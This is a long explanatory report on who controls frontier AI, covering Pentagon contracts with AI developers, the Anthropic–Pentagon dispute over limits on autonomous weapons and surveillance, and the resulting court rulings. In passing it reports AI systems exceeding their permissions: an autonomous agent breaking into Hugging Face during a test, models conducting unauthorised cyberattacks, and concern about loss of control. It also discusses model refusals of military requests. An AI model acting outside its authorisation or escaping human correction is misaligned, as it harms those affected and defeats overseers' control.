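# Military contracts for frontier AI, and who should control superintelligence

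## What it means to control powerful AI, and who the parties are

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the few companies that build them. In the United States those companies are private. The government buys their models, examines some of them before release and, since June 2026, has delayed or interrupted the release of others. In February 2026 the US Defense Department (the Pentagon) and Anthropic, one of the leading developers, fell out publicly over a contract. Anthropic wanted the contract to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon rejected those limits, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic sued.

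*Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, a commentary in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian defence think tank, argues that the two disputed uses mattered less than the question of who controls a technology with growing power over people's lives. That question becomes harder if AI comes to exceed human ability, because whoever decides whether, how and for whom to build such a system would hold unusual power over everyone else. That decision-maker can be called a "steward", provided the word includes a duty to answer for the result.

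### The parties

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, a critic of the administration, puts three American developers clearly ahead: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, through its laboratory DeepMind. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX, competes with them and supplies the Pentagon. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia build frontier models too, as do the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are beyond the reach of American contracts and most American law.

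The Pentagon is the military customer. Since September 2025 the government has also called it the Department of War. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a paper by Harris and Cho from Congress's research service, describes this as a "secondary" name. The Pentagon's role goes beyond buying, because it includes the National Security Agency. Under an executive order of June 2026, that agency's director decides which models are capable enough at cyberattack and defence to merit special government attention.

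The White House sets policy for the other agencies. The Commerce Department controls exports and houses the government's small centre for testing AI models. A new Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, coordinates the administration's work (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

Congress could settle much of the argument by statute but has not. Lawmakers have several bills before them but no consensus on which ideas belong in a final law, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take over in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found them eager to use the majority but unsure what form AI legislation would take. The courts decide whether the government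 had the legal power to do what it did to a company, not how anyone should build a model.

### How a developer makes a model

Developers build a model in stages, and someone can exercise control at each. They first collect and clean a very large body of data. In the next stage, pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts missing pieces of the data, and a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024). A later edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), projects that the computing cost of pre-training will pass $1 billion for some models by 2027. That cost alone limits how many organisations can build them.

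Pre-training produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. Developers then fine-tune it with curated feedback and specialised data to make it follow instructions, refuse certain requests and favour some kinds of answer over others. Much of the work of alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend, happens at this stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in ability also come increasingly from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it produces an answer. A rule based only on the size of the first training run will therefore miss part of what makes a model powerful.

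Next the developer connects the model to tools, databases, filters and standing instructions, and deploys it. A developer can release one family of models in several forms. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a model very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. On the same day it sold Fable 5 to the public, which it described as a model of the same class made safe for general use. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can later update, restrict or withdraw the model, but it gives up that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone can keep a copy.

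### Five powers

Control over a model is really a bundle of five powers, and in the United States different people hold them.

| Power | Stage at which it applies | Holder in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| To decide whether a model is built | Before pre-training | The companies |
| To shape its values | Mostly fine-tuning | The companies |
| To decide who gets access | Deployment | The companies in law; for the strongest models, largely the White House in practice |
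| To set the purposes it may serve | Contracts and usage policies | Disputed between companies and the Pentagon |
| To stop it | After deployment | The companies directly; the government by indirect means |

No federal law requires a company to get permission before it trains a model. The government also lacks the leverage that comes from funding an invention. *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI* (Pyzyk, 2026) contrasts AI with the internet, which grew out of Pentagon-funded research and whose address system the US government supervised for decades. Washington played no comparable part in commercial AI, and only the laboratories hold the weights. Two proposals in Congress would restrict what companies can build. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would let federal officials limit how fast a company's models gain in capability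 (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford consider its biggest weakness.

**Values.** Outsiders can see this power least, because the companies write the feedback and choose the data, and users see only the finished behaviour. In September 2026 six companies promised, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to monitor the alignment of their models during training. The federal testing centre could check such promises, but it has no permanent head and a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has also stopped publishing its safety reports, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press report. Conner worries that officials could secretly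 demand changes to a model's content as a condition of release, though he offers no evidence that this has happened.

The company's own staff could also lose some of this power through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. The further this goes, the more training decisions pass from people to models. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are already harder to oversee. The SAFE AI Act would let officials insist on "meaningful human oversight" of such research.

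**Access.** Until the middle of 2026, developers chose their own early customers. Anthropic gave about 50 partners a preview of its Mythos model in April, and OpenAI had a similar scheme. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under its voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners jointly with officials. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises mandatory licensing.

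Ten days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer and restored them when the department lifted the restriction on 30 June. During the restriction, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that this was at the government's request. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer. In July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

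Conner calls the result licensing under another name and says it contradicts the June order. Conner has good evidence that it is licensing in practice, because OpenAI changed its launch and said why. The claim of contradiction is weaker, since Section 3(c) limits only its own section and the Commerce Department acted through export controls, a separate power. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report whose central claim rests on two unnamed people. Publishing the framework would help settle the matter. The administration finished it in August but had still not released it in mid-October, so even the list of models it covers was unclear, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*.

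**Purposes.** For most customers, the developer's usage policy, which is part of the contract, sets out what they may not do with its model. The Pentagon prefers contracts that allow "all lawful uses", with no further limits from the company. Its spending gives it little leverage. Anthropic's 2025 contract was worth at most $200 million, while its annualised revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026, by the figures that Harris and Cho collect. The Pentagon instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk twice, under different statutes. This designation is a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it lets the Pentagon bar the supplier from military systems and from contractors' military work. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August 2026, along with an instruction that military contractors cease all business with Anthropic. An appeals court in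 Washington upheld the other in September. The Pentagon may therefore remove a supplier from its own systems for now, but it may not order its contractors to stop all business with that supplier.

Whoever runs a model can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. The government's restriction covered only foreign nationals, but the company chose to shut out everyone. No agency yet has a general power to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would give that power to the Department of Homeland Security, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal test. The bill covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's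 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill as introduced would probably not have covered it.

The fifth power, to switch an AI system off, also depends on the switch working. If humans can no longer correct or stop the system, an outcome called loss of control, nobody holds that power, even if the law grants it to someone.

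### Superintelligence, and the order that borrowed its name

Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Popular definitions vary slightly. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* describes it as machines surpassing people in every domain, a stage that follows artificial general intelligence, or AI that roughly equals a human. Associated Press applies the word to any model that exceeds human-level intelligence. By all of these definitions, companies are trying to build superintelligence but have not yet released it.

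On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which instructs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they would have written "Artificial Intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines the new term exactly as federal law already defines "artificial intelligence". The definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans define, so it includes email spam filters.

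The order has little legal effect. It changes no statute and binds no private party, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter. It did give the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which only Congress could adopt. The order has a larger effect on public argument. In September the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises his speech as a statement about "SI", the government's new term for AI of every kind. Someone who knows only the researchers' sense would think he meant machines that outthink all of humanity, which is the sense used in the dispute over a steward.

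Many people now treat that dispute as urgent. By December 2026 frontier models were solving complex, multistep problems on their own and writing their own internal code, Associated Press reported, and some had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Hashim and colleagues quote OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calling that same week for standards to keep people in control "as we approach superintelligence". Others expect superintelligence to take decades, but the contests over access, purposes and stopping have already begun with the models on sale today.

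There are four common positions on who should control superintelligence. Supporters of government control think a state answerable to its citizens should own or direct the work. Supporters of private development think companies should build superintelligence under laws that legislatures write and courts enforce. A third camp thinks no company or government can be trusted with it, and that nobody should build it until that changes. Supporters of international control think states should govern it jointly, through a treaty or a common institution.

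## What the Pentagon buys from frontier AI companies

The Pentagon is mostly a customer of frontier AI companies, and its purchases are a good guide to how much influence it has over their models. It began with four small development contracts in 2025. By late 2026 it was also buying models for a department-wide chatbot platform and for its classified networks.

### The 2025 contracts

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads its adoption of AI, awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it announced contracts with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model works through a series of steps toward a goal instead of answering a single question (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon did not name the missions, though it had earlier shown interest in intelligence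 analysis, logistics and data collection (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

The contracts are two-year "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from most federal contracting rules. The two sides can negotiate every term, including rights to data and intellectual property. Since 2016 the Pentagon has also been able to move a successful prototype into production without another competition. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) attributes the spread of these agreements to officials who wanted to attract technology companies put off by slow federal bidding. Frank Kendall, who oversaw Pentagon buying under President Obama, warned in the same article that a poorly written agreement makes it very hard to hold the contractor to account. In 2021 and 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general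 found that the department did not know how many such agreements it had or what they were worth.

The $200 million figure is the most the Pentagon may spend under each agreement, and it has committed far less. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon legally committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, about 1% of the ceiling. The total was still about $2 million at the end of March 2026, according to a contracts database entry, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, which also shows that the Pentagon had extended the work by a year, to June 2027. Anthropic's agreement started with the same sum (HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*). In October 2025 the military's Cyber Command separately committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for training on an AI platform (HigherGov's *HB00012690001*), more than the Pentagon had by then committed under OpenAI's $200 million contract.

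### GenAI.mil

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform on which its 3 million troops, civilian staff and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini came first, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude. ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government arrived on 31 August 2026. OpenAI had been preparing a version that could handle sensitive unclassified information since February, and in June one of its officials still expected to launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

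The Department of War reported in *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* that GenAI.mil passed one million users within two months. By June 2026 it had 1.5 million, and officials were recommending it for drafting reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). In September the Pentagon's top AI officer said it had more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

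These counts show how many people opened the tool, but little about how much it helped them. For *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) interviewed officials who had used it and asked not to be named. One refuses to look at any work that staff have not run through AI at least once. Another pays for Claude at home and finishes in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. That official could not connect GenAI.mil to other software or an inbox, or use it to build agents. The Pentagon had announced in May that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, so either some staff have features that others lack or the Pentagon counts some very simple tools as agents.

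### Classified networks

Valinsky reports in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* that Claude was the only AI model available on the Pentagon's classified network until early 2026. The Pentagon reached agreements with xAI and OpenAI in February, as its talks with Anthropic collapsed. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense reported in *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) that Oracle joined a few hours after the first announcement, which is why some accounts count seven.

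The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* said that the companies would deploy their products for "lawful operational use" at Impact Levels 6 and 7, two of the Pentagon's security grades for cloud computing. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret, and Level 7 covers highly restricted classified work, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). GenAI.mil's models are cleared for Level 5, the highest grade for sensitive unclassified data.

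A Pentagon official said that some companies had active contracts while others had yet to sign formal ones, the Miami Herald reported, and the department would not say what it was paying any of them. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that Congress had not received the terms either. She asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, a startup that had yet to release a model publicly. She also asked whether any official had discussed the award with the president's eldest son, a partner at a venture capital firm that invested in Reflection, but offered no evidence that one had.

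Moving existing work off Claude took longer than signing up its competitors. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved and that he expected to finish by the end of the month. Work on the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that the military uses to follow a battlefield and recognise targets, had moved months earlier. Michael called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both, but he is a party to the dispute and gave no measurements.

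### What the money pays for

The simplest thing the Pentagon buys is access to a model that a company has already built for other customers. For ordinary office work, this can cost almost nothing. In August 2025 the government's central purchasing agency announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). At that price, OpenAI is clearly seeking future business.

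Security takes more work. Commercial chatbots normally run on servers shared with the public, where the Pentagon cannot send classified data. Someone has to run the model in an approved facility and get approval for each level of data sensitivity. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), a New York Times article, explains that Anthropic shortened this process by connecting Claude to Palantir software that was already approved for classified work. Amazon supplied the computing infrastructure for Anthropic's government models. The need for secure hosting probably explains why the May list includes cloud companies as well as model developers.

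The Pentagon also pays companies to adapt models to military tasks. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would work with defence staff to find promising uses and then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data".

Journalists and officials use "military-tuned" and "government-tuned" for models that have been changed to different degrees. Anthropic says it custom-built its Claude Gov models for national security customers. OpenAI has also promised custom models for national security, according to The Washington Times. But the Pentagon's description of ChatGPT Mil focuses on product features, namely chat, file handling, project folders and customised assistants inside a secure environment. A "military-tuned" model may therefore be a retrained model, or something close to the commercial model with different settings and stricter hosting. The Pentagon has not paid for the expensive pre-training stage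 in either case.

The contracts also pay for expertise, and on this point the best evidence comes from a lawsuit.

### The contract records

On 8 September 2026 the news site The Intercept published two articles based on more than 400 pages of contract documents. It had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act with the help of a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The government redacted many of the pages. The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright, and it disclosed this conflict of interest.

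The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes a two-way exchange in all four of the 2025 contracts. The Pentagon could give the companies test data drawn from military problems, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief officials on how their models performed and on likely future trends, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, and join simulated crisis exercises. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI. All four companies were to forecast the risks of future models so that the military could avoid "strategic surprise".

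Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to that last task. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and emphasised risks that suit them. The Pentagon may struggle to assess the risks better on its own. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questions whether the department has the data it needs to check the proprietary systems it buys.

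OpenAI's amended contract of 27 February 2026, which covers classified networks, goes beyond advice. OpenAI agreed to place its own engineers with the military to help staff install and use its models. The engineers may work in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations in a region or domain. The government blacked out the contract's entire section on "System Oversight". The Intercept found no such section in the documents on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks, which may include one.

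Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found that an updated contract, labelled P00003, called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that the model should decline as few military requests as possible. A separate document, which OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of a P00003.

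OpenAI says The Intercept received an early draft, and that OpenAI rejected the wording and kept it out of the final contract. The Pentagon also denies that the parties agreed to it. Three details count against that account. The records request covered only final documents, none of the released pages is marked as a draft, and the Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed that the document was the signed version. A few hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed time to investigate.

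There is strong evidence that the Pentagon asked for the clause, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it, and an unredacted copy of the signed contract would settle the question. The Pentagon may have had an ordinary reason for asking. Developers train public models to refuse many questions about weapons, and a military analyst may need to ask such questions every day. But developers also use refusals to limit what customers can do with a model. By asking for fewer refusals, the Pentagon was trying to influence the model's values, which the company otherwise controls.

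### Uses in operations

The strongest evidence of use comes from officers speaking on the record, and most of it concerns staff work and computer networks. In an October 2026 speech, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said his command was building a workforce of AI agents to run, defend and attack networks. He said humans still checked all of the agents' work, but the command planned to let agents do more alone as they proved reliable (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

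A month later Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The team builds such tools on platforms including GenAI.mil and Maven, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Hetrick was rating his own team's work, and neither officer said which company's model his agents used.

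Anthropic confirmed in 2025 that Palantir had integrated Claude into work on classified networks, where it processed and analysed large amounts of data. Evidence about its role in specific operations is weaker. During the war against Iran in March 2026, two people familiar with the technology told The New York Times that the military was using Anthropic's models. The Intercept recounts a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used them in its bombing campaign, including for "target identification". Together, the two newspapers' reports make it likely that Claude was used in the war, but neither shows how much its output affected any particular strike.

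The company may not know either, since a developer can lose sight of what people do with its model once the model runs on a classified network. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

The least supported claim is that Claude helped in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, attributes the claim to Al Jazeera and does not describe what the model did.

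### A customer and adapter

The companies depend little on these contracts for revenue. OpenAI's contract has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion in late November 2026, so the contract is worth at most about 0.2% of revenue. BusinessWorld's *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* gives annualised revenue of $10 billion when OpenAI signed, which would have made the share 1%. The Pentagon had committed $2 million by March 2026, and spread over two years that is about 0.002% of the $50 billion.

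The undisclosed payments under the May agreements could raise these figures, but probably not by enough to matter. If the Pentagon paid OpenAI $1 billion a year, ten times the annual ceiling of the first contract, that would still be only 2% of the company's revenue. Private investors provide far more money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to Adevărul, about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract.

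Defence money once did much more to develop new technology than it has for frontier AI. In the late 1950s Fairchild Semiconductor, the company whose products gave Silicon Valley its name, received defence contracts to make silicon semiconductors. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded and helped develop the foundations of computing and the internet, and that its support later led to self-driving cars and Apple's Siri assistant. The military paid for this work before a commercial market existed, whereas frontier AI companies built their models with private money for a worldwide market and then sold the Pentagon access.

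Even a few million dollars can shape a company if it comes early enough. In-Q-Tel, the investment fund of the US intelligence agencies, put about $2 million into Palantir's first round of funding, and Palantir's business grew around government work. The Pentagon's first payment to OpenAI was almost the same amount, but OpenAI already had billions in revenue and hundreds of millions of users. The Pentagon can set its own terms for missiles and aircraft carriers because it is the only buyer. In Silicon Valley it is "not even an important minority buyer", Lauren Dailey, a former Pentagon procurement specialist, said in 2021. As a customer, it helps adapt frontier AI products but does not fund the development of the underlying models.

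The Pentagon does have other sources of leverage:

- **Competition between suppliers.** The department says that it wants to avoid dependence on one vendor, and it can now replace one model with another. Valinsky suggested that signing so many of Anthropic's competitors could put pressure on the company, and Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped for exactly that.
- **Access to data and missions.** Companies cannot get classified test problems or operational feedback from any other American customer on the same scale. The exchange terms in the 2025 contracts make this part of the bargain.
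- **Testing.** The Pentagon's National Security Agency runs the voluntary tests under the June 2026 executive order, as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. A company that wants a smooth launch has reason to stay on good terms with it.
- **Exclusion.** The Pentagon can designate a supplier a supply-chain risk, as it did with Anthropic.

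A supplier also has leverage while the military depends on its model. Anthropic had this leverage in February 2026, when Claude was the only model on the classified network. It gave up some of it by promising a smooth handover to another provider if the Pentagon dropped the company, and about six months later the military had moved most of the work. Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, at least ten times the most its 2025 contract could have paid, although no court has assessed the figure.

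## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on use

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic over two clauses in the company's usage policy that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides were exchanging courteous emails in December 2025, but by March 2026 the dispute had led to a government-wide ban. By late September, two federal courts had disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully.

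The fullest account of the facts is Judge Rita Lin's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lin ruled for Anthropic, but the government did not dispute most of the events she describes.

### The two limits

Anthropic wrote a looser usage policy for the Pentagon than for its commercial customers. The policy let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It also allowed the military to use Claude in weapons development, according to *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), a report on the conservative news site RedState.

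Lethal autonomous warfare means an attack in which the machine makes the decisions. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court described how Claude might do this by identifying a target, determining that it met the conditions for attack, and launching the strike. The limit on surveillance covered only Americans.

Both limits had applied since the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. During that time, a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Lin found no sign that anyone in the department had called the company a supply-chain risk before late February 2026.

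### From the negotiations to the ban

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

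On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services. That made the Pentagon's negotiating position a rule for all suppliers and left Michael little room to make an exception for one of them.

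The argument had also become public. In a long essay published in January, Amodei called for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on 12 February. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he said other vendors had never raised them and no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and from other agencies. He also raised the possibility of instead using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

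On 26 February, Amodei refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the request.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth directed his department, also in a post, to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity" with the company.

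### Two designations under two laws

On 2 March, the next business day after the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum that explained why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, relying on two statutes with similar purposes but different wording. Anthropic received notice a day later.

In 2010 Congress passed the law that became 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it worried that a global electronics industry had left military systems open to attack. The law lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it.

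The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to disrupt or manipulate how it works. Only the D.C. Circuit can review a decision under this law, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington.

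Negotiations continued even then. On the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." The two sides never signed it, and the next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days.

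### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's main argument is that a company should not decide how the country fights. Voters elect a president, who commands the armed forces and appoints the officials who run them, and Congress and the courts limit what those officials may do. If a company adds its own limits, executives whom nobody elected can rule out actions that the law allows. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, the think tank behind the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, adds that a supplier can endanger an operation without meaning to, because the power to withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it is enough.

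The Pentagon also argued on practical grounds that commanders need to know before an operation starts that their software will work. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative account of the Washington case, lists refusals from the court record that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. According to Michael, Anthropic said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. A military planner could reasonably object to making that call during an attack.

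An incident during an overseas operation increased the Pentagon's doubts. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about the use of Claude in the operation. RedState reports that Anthropic put into the record press accounts identifying the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop it.

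These arguments give the Pentagon a good reason to change suppliers. They are a weaker reason to call Anthropic a danger to national security, because the department could refuse the terms and buy from someone else, as it later did. A supplier that states its conditions before the sale has less power over an operation than one that reveals them halfway through. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so unpredictability is just as much a problem with Claude's replacements.

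Michael has since described the disagreement more broadly. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, partly reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. That does not match the two limits in the court record. He may have meant the stricter commercial terms that apply to many defence contractors, but he did not say so.

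### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. It objected to the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare because it thought the model was not good enough. Such models sometimes depart from their trainers' aims or repeat mistaken judgments from their training data, and the risk grows when they act with little human supervision. In a weapon, such an error can kill the wrong people. Amodei told Michael on 15 January that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was not questioning the military's expertise in running operations.

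On surveillance, Amodei objected mainly to the state of the law. He argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate. For example, an official may lawfully look up one person's public records, and a model could do the same for millions of people and combine the results. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this if the law allows it. Anthropic also feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

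The Pentagon answers that if Claude is unreliable, the military can find that out in its own tests and decide not to put it in a weapon, since being allowed every lawful use does not oblige it to try them all. It also argues that Congress should close any gaps in surveillance law, because a company that does so by contract is making public policy without a public mandate.

Anthropic can reply that refusing to sell a product for a particular use is not governing. But the reliability argument for its limit on weapons should weaken as models improve, and Amodei tied that argument to "today's technology". The argument for its limit on surveillance should get stronger, because a more capable model can find more in the same data. If Anthropic gave its real reasons, it should eventually be willing to drop the limit on weapons while keeping the limit on surveillance until the law changes.

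### The California ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment on nearly all of its claims, meaning she saw no factual dispute on them that needed a trial.

Lin began with the evidence, which she called "slim". Michael's memorandum was the government's whole rationale, and much of it rested on a mistake. He had written that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic showed that once it has delivered a model to a classified system, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers must separately test and approve each new version. The government stopped defending Michael's claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides whether to install future versions,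 and that other software suppliers could corrupt their products too.

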